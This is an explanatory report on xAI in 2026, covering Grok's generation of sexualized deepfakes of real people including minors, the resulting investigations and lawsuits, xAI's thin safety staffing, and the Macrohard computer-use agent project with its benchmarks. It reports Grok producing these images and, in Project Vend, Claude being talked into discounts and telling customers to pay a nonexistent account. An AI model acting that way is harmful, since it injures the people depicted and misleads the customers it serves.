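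Bloomberg's hourly figure is the most useful for scale because it covers a whole day and counts pictures that Grok actually made. It is eleven times the rate Reuters found, partly because it includes every kind of suggestive image, while Reuters counted only one kind of request. *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* put the total at more than a million sexualized images, which is believable because Grok would have reached a million in a little over six days at 6,700 an hour. The two analyses of age are weaker evidence about Grok's overall output, because age had to be judged by appearance and recovered material may not be typical of everything people made.

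At Imagine's February rate of 200 million images a day, 6,700 images an hour would be less than 0.1% of the total. A team that judged itself by how many images it produced could easily have overlooked them.

### The limits xAI set

xAI restricted the tools in stages, and each restriction left other ways to make the same images. On 9 January Grok's account on X stopped posting generated images for users who did not pay. Anyone could still use the "Edit image" button on X, or Grok's own website and app. Charging for the feature may have deterred some people and made others easier to identify, but it did not stop subscribers from making the images.

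On 14 January Musk denied knowing of any naked pictures of minors made by Grok, and put the number at "literally zero". His denial did not cover pictures of children in bikinis or transparent clothing, which were the subject of many of the complaints. Later that day the company announced that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothes. CBS News found on 26 January that verified X users could still do so, as could people using the Grok website and app.

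By 19 March xAI had closed Imagine to free users on the website and app as well. In June Wired reported that Grok was still generating and hosting sexual deepfakes, five months after xAI announced it would stop.

xAI could have applied one rule to the model itself, so that it held wherever people used Grok. Such a rule is hard to design because the model has to determine whether a photo shows a real person, how old the person is and whether the clothing is revealing. A strict filter would also block some harmless requests, such as a swimwear shop's edits to its own advertising. But xAI could have disabled all edits to photographs of people while it worked on a better filter, and it chose to keep most of the tools open instead.

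### Investigations and lawsuits

Three Asian governments acted fastest, cutting off access to Grok, and all three restored it within about three weeks. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access after the company made promises. Investigations elsewhere moved more slowly.

| Place | What authorities did |
|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and restored it on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Suspended Grok on 11 January and restored it on 23 January |
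| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January and restored it on 21 January |
| United Kingdom | Ofcom, the media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the data protection regulator opened its own on 3 February |
| European Union | Announced an investigation in late January |
| France | Searched X's Paris offices on 3 February and summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, which he did not attend |
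| Ireland | The data protection regulator opened an investigation in February, and by 3 March police had 244 of their own |
| United States | California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop the deepfakes on 23 January |
| Canada | The Privacy Commissioner found in June that Grok had violated privacy law |

The French case started with allegations about X's algorithms and data extraction, and prosecutors later added the deepfakes and Holocaust denial. About half of the Irish police investigations concerned child sexual abuse material. The Canadian finding went further than the others because it was a regulator's conclusion about what Grok had done, though not a court judgment.

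Several people who appeared in the images have sued. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, filed a case in New York on 15 January. She said that users had made sexualized images from her photos, including one taken when she was a child. In March three Tennessee teenagers sued in California over child sexual abuse images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them. They asked the court to ban Grok from producing such images. The British member of parliament Jess Asato sued in June for misuse of private information. The city of Baltimore also brought a consumer protection case on 25 March.

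The central dispute is who made the pictures. A spokesperson for X said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which treats the user as the author and Grok as a tool. But an uploader already has the picture, whereas the company's own model produced these pictures and, on X, its own account published them. Some plaintiffs in AI image cases therefore argue that courts should examine the system's design and safeguards, much as they would for a dangerous product. The user is responsible either way, but the company bears more responsibility if it knew about the problem and had a practical way to prevent it. The first reports date from May 2025, which suggests that the company had time to learn of the problem.

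### Who worked on safety?

None of the presenters at the all-hands meeting represented a safety team, and none of the four divisions or the technical teams beneath them had safety as its stated job. The closest was the group of experts who judged Grok's answers. The transcript mentions only truth-seeking and reducing political bias as their work on the model's behavior.

The lack of a safety presentation is weak evidence that xAI had no safety staff. Musk was presenting products and the engineering behind them, and nobody spoke for legal or finance either. Developers often do safety work inside other teams, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests in the same stage that teaches it to follow instructions. The omission does suggest that safety was a low priority in what Musk wanted to tell staff and recruits, less than a month after 35 attorneys general had written to the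 company. It also meant that nobody was presented as the person responsible for safety. Co-founder Jimmy Ba had overseen safety along with research, and he announced on the day of the meeting that he was leaving.

Former employees were much harsher. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," one told Field. Futurism's *Safety Last* quoted more of the interview, in which the same source said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", including in the image model. According to The Decoder, a second source said that many people had grown disillusioned with Grok's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* quoted a claim that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged".

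The claim of zero safety is too strong if taken literally. Norman Mu, who had led safety work on training and reasoning, expressed pride in the company's first official Risk Management Framework, its first model cards (documents that describe a model and its tests) and several rounds of safety training. Mu's farewell message was quoted in a post on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers. According to the post, Vincent Stark, head of product safety, and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behavior, left the same week. The post is a poor source because it credits TechCrunch with interviews that Field conducted, but Mu's message is a direct statement by someone who did the work.

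Both accounts can be true if xAI had a safety team with little influence over what the company released. A risk framework describes dangers and what a developer intends to do about them, and a model card reports tests on a finished model. Neither can stop a release unless someone with authority acts on it. Devin Kim's lawsuit alleges this kind of weakness, and Kim says he complained repeatedly to supervisors that xAI was not making safety a priority, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). If Mu, Stark and Chen all left without replacements, the team would have been even weaker after February.

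Musk responded to the criticism by saying that "everyone's job is safety" (MEXC, *Everyone’s job is safety*, 2026). He is partly right, because the engineers who build a feature understand it best, and a separate department can end up writing reports nobody reads. But those engineers also want to release their work, and xAI moved very quickly. An Imagine presenter boasted of several product updates every day and a new model every other week. At that speed, someone needs the time to test for abuse and the power to hold an update back.

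The January restrictions are the best available test of Musk's approach, because by then everyone at the company must have known about the problem. Fixing it required a single decision covering X, the Grok website and the app. The company announced a rule for X, and twelve days later people could still make the same images on all three.

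## How was Macrohard meant to imitate a company?

Musk told the all-hands meeting that Macrohard would probably become xAI's most important project, because its AI agents would do the work of entire companies. This plan assumed that an agent can do whatever office staff do at their computers, and that a company is little more than that work. By December 2026 agents had come much closer to doing the work. But a company's value also depends on customers, contracts and trust, which agents do not gain just by producing software.

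### Musk's argument

Musk announced Macrohard on X on 22 August 2025, calling the name tongue-in-cheek and the project "very real". According to NDTV, he wrote that because companies like Microsoft do not manufacture hardware themselves, it should in principle be possible to "simulate them entirely with AI". Musk had mentioned the idea in July, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk Takes Aim at Bill Gates’ Microsoft*, and xAI had applied for a trademark on the name three weeks before the announcement.

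Musk later widened the claim. According to Particle.news' *Musk Touts xAI’s ‘Macrohard’ as an AI-Run Software Platform to Rival Microsoft*, he wanted a company that could do anything except manufacture physical products, which it would pay others to make, as Apple does. In February 2026 he told staff that AI should be able to emulate any company whose output is digital, and said this included the most valuable companies in the world.

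The argument has three premises:

1. A software company makes nothing physical.
2. People can therefore do all of its work at a computer.
3. AI can do anything that a person can do at a computer.

The first premise is roughly true as far as manufacturing goes, but Microsoft also runs data centers, which need land, electricity and construction crews. Smaller software companies can rent their computing power, so this objection applies mainly to the largest ones. The second premise is also close to true, since many software companies kept operating during the pandemic with nearly all their staff at home on laptops. The third is a claim about what AI can do, which researchers can test.

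Even if all three are true, it follows only that AI could do the company's work. If agents wrote a perfect copy of Excel, Excel's business customers would still have years of files, trained staff and contracts with Microsoft. A customer paying $30 a month for each of 1,000 employees would save $180,000 a year by switching to a copy at half the price. If each employee lost five hours to the change, at $50 an hour, switching would cost $250,000, which would take almost 17 months to recover.

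An AI agent cannot be legally liable, so a company with human directors would also have to sign the contracts and pay damages if the software lost a customer's data. Much of what an established company knows is private, such as why one bank needs an unusual feature, and a model cannot learn this from the public web. Hospitals and governments are also slow to trust a supplier with no track record.

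Musk could reply that every start-up lacks these things and some still beat established companies. xAI could sign the contracts and accept liability for its agents. The agents could learn private knowledge as new employees do, by reading a customer's records and asking its staff. If the agents' labor were cheap enough, low prices would attract the first customers, and good service would earn their trust.

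This is a good answer to the objection that an AI company is impossible, but it reduces the claim from simulating Microsoft to founding a start-up with very cheap labor. Microsoft could use similar agents to cut its own costs and would still have its customers. Macrohard would therefore have needed agents that were clearly better or cheaper than anyone else's for long enough to win those customers.

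### How an agent uses a computer

Toby Pohlen, who led the division, told the meeting that "we're giving computers to computers". His team was building what xAI called a human emulator, which would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer, including using advanced engineering and medical tools. He expected AI to design entire rocket engines.

Most computer-use agents work in the same loop as other AI agents, but they see the result of each action as a picture of the screen:

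1. Ordinary software takes a picture of the screen and sends it to the model, along with the goal and a record of earlier steps.
2. The model identifies what is on the screen and chooses the next action.
3. It writes the action as a short instruction, such as a click 640 pixels from the left and 380 from the top, or some text to type.
4. The software carries out the instruction and takes a new picture.

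Suppose a company ordered 40 chairs at $120 each and has received an invoice for $4,800. The agent opens the invoice, reads the order number, clicks the search box in the accounting program and types the number. The next screenshot shows the order, and its price and quantity match the invoice. The agent then opens the delivery record, which shows that only 38 chairs arrived. It calculates that the company owes 38 × $120 = $4,560, enters that amount for approval and writes to the supplier about the other $240.

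The agent might click one row too high and open the wrong order, which is easy to catch because the next screenshot shows the wrong supplier's name. It might also stop as soon as the invoice matches the order and never check the delivery record. Nothing on the screen would look wrong, so the agent has to apply the rule that the company pays only for what it has received.

### Screens instead of connectors

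An agent can often work faster and more reliably through an API than through the screen. But someone has to build and maintain a connection to each program, and some programs have no API. One Macrohard engineer told the meeting that "80 to 90, 95%" of the world's software has a graphical interface, with windows, buttons and menus for people to use.

He gave no source for the figure, and a program with a graphical interface may also have an API. But his argument doesn't depend on the exact number, because a person may have to step in if even one old program lacks an API. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the same argument in September 2026, complaining that AI had been waiting for people to build connectors to tools that humans could already use. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that in the company's earliest days, OpenAI's researchers had discussed an agent that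 worked through pixels, keyboards and mice.

Many agents avoid the screen when they can. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) criticizes agents for spending enormous amounts of computing on ways around clicking. An accountant would not care whether an agent scrolled through the invoices or read them with a script, as long as the amounts were right. But some programs can only be operated through the screen, and those were the programs that made a human emulator worth building.

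xAI wanted its emulator to work in real time. In March 2026 Musk described an agent that processes live video of the screen along with keyboard and mouse actions, according to LexisNexis. An agent that relies on screenshots acts on a picture that may be several seconds old. If a new invoice arrives in the meantime and pushes the list down by a row, the agent clicks on the wrong one. It also struggles with anything that moves, such as a video it has to edit. An agent that watches continuously can correct itself in the middle of a movement.

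Continuous video takes far more computing than occasional screenshots. One screenshot every five seconds is 12 images a minute, while video at ten frames a second is 600, or 50 times as many. The model also has to respond in a fraction of a second, which favors a small model, and small models are usually worse at planning long tasks.

### A million emulators

Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer on the project, said on the *Relentless* podcast in January 2026, shortly before he left xAI, that the company was already testing emulators as employees. Colleagues had messaged him to ask why an employee listed under him on the organization chart was not in that day, and the employee was an AI. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Testing ‘Employees’ That Aren’t Human* also relayed his account of a project that one human engineer led with about 20 agents.

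The emulators were meant to work at about eight times human speed, and xAI eventually wanted to run up to a million of them at once. An emulator that ran at that speed for all 168 hours of the week could do the work of about 34 people with 40-hour weeks (8 × 168 / 40), and a million could do the work of about 34 million. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the emulators never wait for a slow program or a human answer and that their work is as good as a person's.

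To run Macrohard cheaply, xAI was considering using the computers in idle Teslas. A parked Tesla already has an AI chip, a battery and an internet connection, so xAI would have to build fewer data centers. But if the owner drove away in the middle of a task, another machine would have to take over. Customers would also have to accept that other people's cars would process their business data, such as invoices.

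### How errors add up

If one invoice takes 25 actions, four invoices take 100. An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of processing all four without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per action, the chance is 90%.

An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better. If *e* is the error rate per action, *r* the share of errors that the agent repairs and *n* the number of actions, then

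chance of success = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If an agent makes an error in 1% of its actions and repairs 90% of those errors, it succeeds 90% of the time over 100 actions. Apart from the time it takes, repairing nine errors in ten is as good as making a tenth as many. Some errors can't be repaired, however. An agent can correct an amount before it submits a payment, but afterwards it has to ask the supplier for the money back. It should check most carefully just before steps it can't undo.

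### From agents to a firm

In July 2025, Musk planned for Grok to create "hundreds of specialized coding and image/video generation/understanding agents", quoted in the newsletter The AI Man. Once these agents had written a program, AI would imitate people using it in virtual machines (computers simulated in software), and the agents would keep improving it until it was excellent. This is a sensible way to develop software because the agents get feedback without waiting for real customers.

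A firm also has to choose its products, set budgets and decide whose mistake to fix first. Musk's outline gave a rough number of agents and their specialties, but not which agent would be in charge, what the agents could spend or sign, or when a person would step in. In February, the presenters added the human emulator and promised "end-to-end orchestration across the desktop", which is more a goal than a design.

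These details matter because errors also build up between agents. If a product passes through ten agents in turn and each does its part correctly 95% of the time, the product will be free of errors 60% of the time. If a reviewer catches 80% of each agent's errors, this rises to 90%. But a reviewer built on the same model may overlook the same errors, and if it catches only 40%, the figure is 74%.

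The number of agents is no longer the main obstacle. In November 2026 Anthropic gave the example of an engineer who used Claude Fable 5.2 to write an operating system from scratch in eight days, with over 1,000 subagents (agents directed by another agent). Vonk (2026) cautioned in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* that a thousand agents also produce a thousand times as much work to check. An operating system is easier to check than a pricing plan because it either starts and runs programs or does not, while a pricing plan's failure may take a year to appear.

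### How good are the agents?

Pohlen called computer use one of the last areas in which AI was significantly worse than people. On short tasks, that gap had nearly closed by the summer of 2026. OSWorld, a standard test, gives an agent tasks that take a person about two minutes in ordinary desktop programs. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in a checked version of the test. *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026) reports that an agent from a company in Zhejiang, China, reached 90.2% on OSWorld in August.

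Longer tasks were much harder. *OSWorld 2.0*, published in June 2026, introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim in an old web portal. It must find the right amount on messy receipts, trace the purchase through email and bank records, and respond to a new message that changes the task. It also has to notice an inconsistency that only the user can explain, and ask about it.

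The best agent, again Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of these tasks, although it earned 54.8% of the available points with credit for partial progress. The agents were good at individual clicks but failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

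The gap between the two scores also indicates that errors come in clusters. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. If the agent had passed each one independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed almost no tasks. It completed a fifth of them, so it must have done some tasks well throughout and others badly. The formula for independent errors is therefore only a rough guide. An early misunderstanding can spoil a whole task, while an agent that understands the task may get through hundreds of steps without trouble.

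Scores had risen a lot by September. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks and earned 77.9% of the points, according to Anthropic figures relayed by the software company Vellum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI's new model earned 72.6% of the points on the part of the test that works without the internet. The two results are not comparable, because Anthropic used modified tasks and grading.

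Astra took about 40 minutes per task. If the offline tasks take people as long as the full set does, that is 2.4 times human speed, and xAI's target of eight times would mean 12 minutes. OpenAI measured the time in simulations. An agent that finishes early but leaves part of the task undone has not matched a person's speed.

Other tests of office work also show rapid progress:

| Test | Work | Earlier model | Newer model |
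|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | GPT-5.6 Sol: 18.1% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 53.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks with many steps | GPT-5.6 Sol: 53.6% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 64.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance jobs | Claude Fable 5.1: 17.9% | Claude Fable 5.2: 41.3% |

AI companies published all of these scores. The AutomationBench lead comes from Anthropic's own comparison, reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Favoritism is less likely there because the comparison puts Google's model ahead of Anthropic's, which scored 51.4%. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is the 59.3% that OpenAI gave for GPT-6 Astra plus the 5.2-point gain reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

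The Remote Labor Index comes closest to Macrohard's purpose because it uses real jobs of the kind companies give to freelancers. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that this gain alone established that the model could handle previously impossible tasks. The model still failed at almost six jobs in ten.

Scoring methods can make agents look either worse or better than they are. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) checked 150 attempts that five tests had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong, mostly because the grader rejected an acceptable answer. At that rate, an agent that scored 80% should have scored about 83%. The audit did not cover attempts marked as successes, some of which may also have been marked incorrectly.

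Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, found an error in the other direction by grading more than 2,800 intermediate goals instead of only the final result. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. Dong listed misplaced clicks among the causes of failure, while Qian found that poor planning and checking mattered more. Better clicking will probably help less from now on, because GPT-6 Astra already scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right place on a screen, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

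An agent with access to a company's bank account also has to avoid doing damage. On OpenAI's own safety test, which uses tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior, Astra failed 2.4% of the time, down from 22% for Sol. Failures should be far rarer in ordinary work. But even at a hundredth of Astra's rate, a million emulators each doing ten tasks a day would cause 2,400 incidents daily.

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. One group's work is a small sample, but Epoch knew exactly what a good result looked like, which the designers of a general test often don't.

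### Experiments with AI-run companies

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company with internal websites, a chat system and colleagues played by AI. In the 2025 results, the best agent completed about 30% of the 175 tasks without help. The simulation tested AI employees more than it tested an AI company, because the agents did not have to find customers or make a profit.

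Anthropic's Project Vend did test a business. In spring 2025, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from the testing company Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money, and Claude made mistakes that better use of a mouse would not have prevented. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and told some of them to pay into an account that did not exist.

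In a second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools for tracking costs and stock, and added an AI chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic credited the tools and fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, more than the chief executive. An AI manager is a poor safeguard if it is as easy to persuade as the agents it supervises, and this one approved generous treatment of customers far more often than it refused it.

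Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business over a long period. In a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic noted that the model did best at its "high" effort setting, not at the maximum. More computing time per decision therefore did not guarantee a better-run business.

The office shop had help that Macrohard could not have counted on. Anthropic provided the space and the starting money, and most of the customers were Anthropic employees, who had good reason to try a shop run by Claude. The experiment is useful evidence about whether an AI can manage stock and prices, but not about whether an AI company could win customers from an established rival.

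## What became of Macrohard?

Within about a month of the all-hands meeting, xAI had reportedly paused Macrohard, and Musk was presenting it as a joint project with Tesla. By early December 2026 the two companies had shown their agent playing a video game live, but they had not released one that does office work.

### Sixteen days

Business Insider reported on 11 March that Macrohard had stalled. Its sources said that two Macrohard leaders left xAI in February, according to extracts in Briefly's *XAI's Macrohard project stalls as Tesla ramps up a similar AI agent*. Toby Pohlen then took over and left after 16 days. If he started on the day of the meeting, he had left by 26 February.

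Pohlen is unlikely to have caused the project's problems in so short a time. Insiders told Business Insider that Macrohard had had several leaders since its launch and had been difficult to scale up. Musk had also criticized its progress.

Engineers were also leaving the project. Business Insider found nearly two dozen who had identified themselves on X or LinkedIn as working on Macrohard. Most of them had quit xAI or changed teams, more than a dozen in the previous month. Circlo (2026) overstated this finding as more than 20 departures. The count excludes anyone who never mentioned the project online, so it is a better measure of the rate of loss than of the team's size.

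xAI does not seem to have been replacing the people who left, despite the appeals for recruits at the February meeting. Circlo noted that xAI's careers page listed no Macrohard openings on the morning of 11 March. Molla, in *Tesla accelerates AI agent push as xAI’s Macrohard falters*, called this an apparent hiring freeze. xAI did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*).

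### The contractors' recordings

Macrohard had also stopped collecting training data. Digital Today reported that more than 600 outside contractors had worked on this until February, and an internal memo mentioned several defects.

Contractors on such projects usually record themselves doing ordinary work on a computer, using software that saves what is on the screen along with every click and keystroke. The model learns to predict the person's next action from what is on the screen, much as a language model learns to predict the next word fragment. The web has plenty of text but few recordings that match screens with clicks, so a developer has to pay people to make them.

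If 600 contractors each recorded five hours a day and acted once every three seconds, they would produce 3.6 million examples daily. A pause of 20 working days would mean 72 million fewer examples. Some of the most useful examples show people correcting mistakes, because a model trained only on recordings of people opening the right order has no example to follow when it opens the wrong one.

A pause can still be the right decision if the recordings are faulty. If the software logs each click half a second late, for example, the model learns to click a button after the screen has changed, and more data only reinforces the error. Someone has to find and fix the fault before work can restart, which is harder when most of the known engineers have left.

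### Musk's announcement

On the day of the Business Insider report, Musk wrote on X that Macrohard, or Digital Optimus, was a joint xAI-Tesla project and part of Tesla's agreement to invest in xAI. Optimus is Tesla's humanoid robot. According to Electrek's *Musk confirms xAI-Tesla joint ‘Digital Optimus’ project* (2026), he said that no other company could yet do this and repeated that the system could in principle emulate entire companies.

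Musk used the names Macrohard and Digital Optimus interchangeably, but Business Insider had described Digital Optimus as a separate Tesla project that was advancing while Macrohard stalled. The technical details fit Business Insider's account better. Molla wrote that xAI had trained Macrohard on screenshots, whereas Tesla's agent reportedly worked from continuous video. Some of Macrohard's work and computing power was also moving to the Tesla team behind Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. Musk was therefore probably putting Macrohard's name on Tesla's project more than he was continuing xAI's. If the contractors had saved only screenshots, their recordings would have been of limited use for training Tesla's model.

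Curry reported that Musk also turned to Tesla for someone to restart Macrohard, choosing its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy. Elluswamy had experience building a system that turns video into actions, although he had built it for cars.

### A fast model and a slow one

The announced design splits the work between two models. Grok, the "master conductor/navigator", interprets the task and decides what to do. A smaller Tesla model processes the past five seconds of screen video and recent mouse and keyboard actions, then carries out the next movement. Musk compared the Tesla model to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1 thinking, which is fast and instinctive, and Grok to System 2, which is slow and deliberate.

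For an invoice that charges for 40 chairs when only 38 arrived, the division of labor might look like this:

1. Grok decides that it needs the delivery record and tells the Tesla model to open it.
2. The Tesla model finds the record on the screen and moves the pointer to it. If a pop-up window gets in the way, the model closes it without waiting for Grok.
3. Grok compares the record with the invoice, works out the lower payment and sends the next instruction.

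The Tesla model would run on AI4, the chip in the company's current driving computers. Musk put the chip's price at $650. Grok would run on xAI's much more expensive Nvidia chips. In the post, as quoted in heise online's *„Macrohard“: Elon Musk announces joint project by xAI and Tesla*, Musk promised "comparatively economical use" of the Nvidia chips.

The savings depend on how often the Tesla model relies on Grok. If an Nvidia chip costs $30,000 and can plan for 50 agents at once, each agent needs $600 of Nvidia hardware and $650 of Tesla hardware, or $1,250 in total. If harder work limits the Nvidia chip to five agents, the Nvidia share rises to $6,000 per agent, and the cheap Tesla chip makes little difference.

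The plan still included the computers in parked Teslas. Basenor's *Tesla & xAI's Digital Optimus* (2026) relayed that the agent would work on all Teslas with AI4. The Chinese blogger 瓦砾村夫 wrote in *马斯克：特斯拉AI在AI4芯片上可以打到暗黑破坏神折磨II了* (2026) that a later plan would also put dedicated units at Tesla's Supercharger stations, where they could use spare electricity. Unlike parked cars, these units could not be driven away during a task.

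### Driving and office work

Tesla's driving software, Full Self-Driving, turns video from a car's cameras into steering, acceleration and braking. Elluswamy said that the computer agent uses the same technology "end to end", meaning that a trained network goes from images to actions without hand-written rules for each situation. The agent receives streaming video of a screen and produces mouse movements and keystrokes. In both cases the model must pick out what matters in a moving picture and respond quickly.

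Reaction speed matters much less in office work than in driving. A car at 60 miles an hour covers about 27 meters every second, so a slow decision can kill someone. A fast agent saves time in an office, but accounting software waits for input, so processing an invoice rarely requires split-second reactions.

Office work also requires a longer memory than driving. Five seconds of video is often enough to see that the car ahead is braking, but an agent paying a supplier may need a figure it read 20 minutes ago or an exception a manager approved last month. The Tesla model's five-second window cannot hold either, so Grok has to store them and supply them at the right time.

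Office work also has few equivalents to the rules of the road. A red light means stop in every city, but a button marked "Post" might record a payment in one program and publish a message in another. Driving errors also tend to show up at once, as a swerve or a collision, while a wrong payment can go unnoticed until the end of the year. Office work is easier in one respect, because an agent that is unsure can stop and ask, which is not always safe on a motorway.

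Tesla's technology therefore helps most with individual clicks, which agents already handle fairly well. Agents struggle with memory and checking on the long tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, and the new design leaves those mostly to Grok.

### Tesla's shareholders

Some Tesla shareholders already thought Musk had taken xAI's business from them. In June 2024 the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund sued him in Delaware for breach of fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of a company's leaders to put its interests before their own. The fund says he diverted Tesla's AI staff, Nvidia chips and strategic focus to xAI, and wants the court to make him give his xAI stake to Tesla.

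Musk had maintained that Tesla and xAI did different things. In September 2024 he wrote that Tesla had "no need to license anything from xAI" and that xAI's models were too large for the computers in Tesla's cars. Electrek argued that the joint project invalidated this defense and reduced Tesla to a supplier of hardware for xAI's intelligence.

Musk's technical point still holds, because Grok would run on xAI's servers and not in the cars. But a Tesla agent takes its instructions from Grok, so it is hard to say that Tesla has no use for xAI's technology. Electrek's description of Tesla's role also seems too harsh, since Tesla built the model that operates the computer and supplied the project's leader. That may not comfort the shareholders, some of whom objected to Musk moving Tesla's people into xAI, as Curry reported.

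Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, made the case for the partnership when the company disclosed its $2 billion investment in January. He said that working more closely with xAI made sense if xAI could speed up Tesla's progress, according to Circlo. This is a reasonable argument for cooperation, but it does not address the lawsuit's main complaint, that Musk should have built the technology at Tesla.

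The investment itself gives Tesla a very small share of whatever Macrohard might earn. At the $230 billion valuation of xAI's last funding round, Tesla's $2 billion bought about 0.9% of the company. After the merger, that stake became less than 0.2% of SpaceX. If SpaceX made $1 billion in profit from the project, Tesla's share would correspond to about $1.7 million. How the two companies divide the income from the product matters far more to Tesla's shareholders.

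### From office worker to Diablo player

In March, Musk expected to launch Digital Optimus in about six months, or around September, according to Basenor, a Tesla accessories seller that took the news from an account on X. The claim is poorly sourced, but if it is right, Digital Optimus missed its expected launch date.

His next updates were about games. In October he said that Digital Optimus could get about halfway through the campaign of the action game Diablo by watching the screen, and that it was also good at the shooting game Counter-Strike and was learning League of Legends. BriefTea's *Tesla's Optimus AI plays Counter-Strike and Diablo by watching, says Musk* pointed out that he gave no video or scores. It also mentioned a Tesla job advertisement for work on agents that browse the web and use professional software, so the company had not given up on office work.

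On 20 November Musk said that the agent, running on AI4, had reached Torment II, one of the game's late difficulty levels. A public demonstration followed on 1 December, the opening day of a new Diablo IV season. Z0RN (2026) reported in *Diablo IV* that the agent, now called Groktimus, appeared in a livestream on SpaceXSI's X account. It reportedly saw only the pixels on the screen and had no access to the game's internal data.

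*刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, described Musk's AI playing Diablo IV with a level 41 character that fought monsters, completed a quest and returned to town for the reward. The system used the design Musk had announced in March, with Grok planning tactics and choosing how to develop the character.

The livestream showed less than Musk had claimed in November. Groktimus played on Hard, well below Torment II, although players begin each season with a new character and can't start at the highest levels. It also played in a group with three people, who may have done much of the fighting. An on-screen panel displayed its keystrokes and mouse positions, but skeptics noted that these could have come from a script or a person. Some South Korean viewers thought they saw someone briefly take over. Musk had warned that the stream of this early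 test version might be embarrassing.

Even if no one helped, Diablo mainly tests the fast half of the system. The test is demanding because the game keeps moving while the model computes its next action. But a player can see almost immediately whether an attack worked, and can try again after dying. An agent that pays the wrong supplier doesn't get such quick feedback and can't simply start over. An independent result on long office tasks would be much better evidence of progress toward Macrohard's original goal.

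The next date Musk has given is 2027, for another game-playing demonstration. 量子位 reported that he expects an Optimus robot to sit at a computer and play that year.

### Grok Bot

SpaceXAI released a different agent, Grok Bot, in about August 2026. A month later it had more than 400,000 weekly users, according to company figures in الإمارات اليوم's *بعد شهر من إطلاقه.. وكيل الذكاء الاصطناعي «جروك بوت» يتجاوز 400 ألف* (2026). No public evidence shows that Grok Bot came from Macrohard, so its release does not fulfill what Musk promised in February.

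However, one of the company's plans for Grok Bot came close to the same idea. Basenor's *SpaceXAI to Livestream Building a Company From Scratch With Grok Bot* (2026) announced a three-day event, due to start on 15 September, in which a small team would use the agent to create a company live. People would still choose the idea and direct the work, so the event would test how much a few founders can do with AI, which is a much easier test than running a company without people.

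## Did xAI have the computing advantage Musk claimed?

xAI built data centers unusually quickly, and by September 2026 it had the largest one in operation. But in the spring of 2026 it was getting much less training out of each chip than its rivals were. In May SpaceX began renting a large part of the capacity to Anthropic and then to Google, the companies it was supposed to outcompute.

### A million H100 equivalents

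In *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, the transcript of the all-hands meeting, Musk said xAI was the first company to train on a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips and was "about to achieve" the first million H100 equivalents in training. Staff in Memphis reported that 300,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips were ready. Musk put the first phase at 330,000 chips and said a second building would add 220,000.

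Nobody at the meeting explained the conversion. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can do about 1,000 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format in training, and a GB300 can do about 2,500 trillion. Each GB300 therefore counts as 2.5 H100s. The table applies that factor to xAI's two Memphis sites. For the older site, Colossus 1, it uses a 2025 estimate by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and data centers.

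| Site | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, H100 and H200 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Colossus 1, GB200 | 30,000 | 75,000 |
| Colossus 2, first building | 330,000 | 825,000 |
| Colossus 2, second building (planned) | 220,000 | 550,000 |

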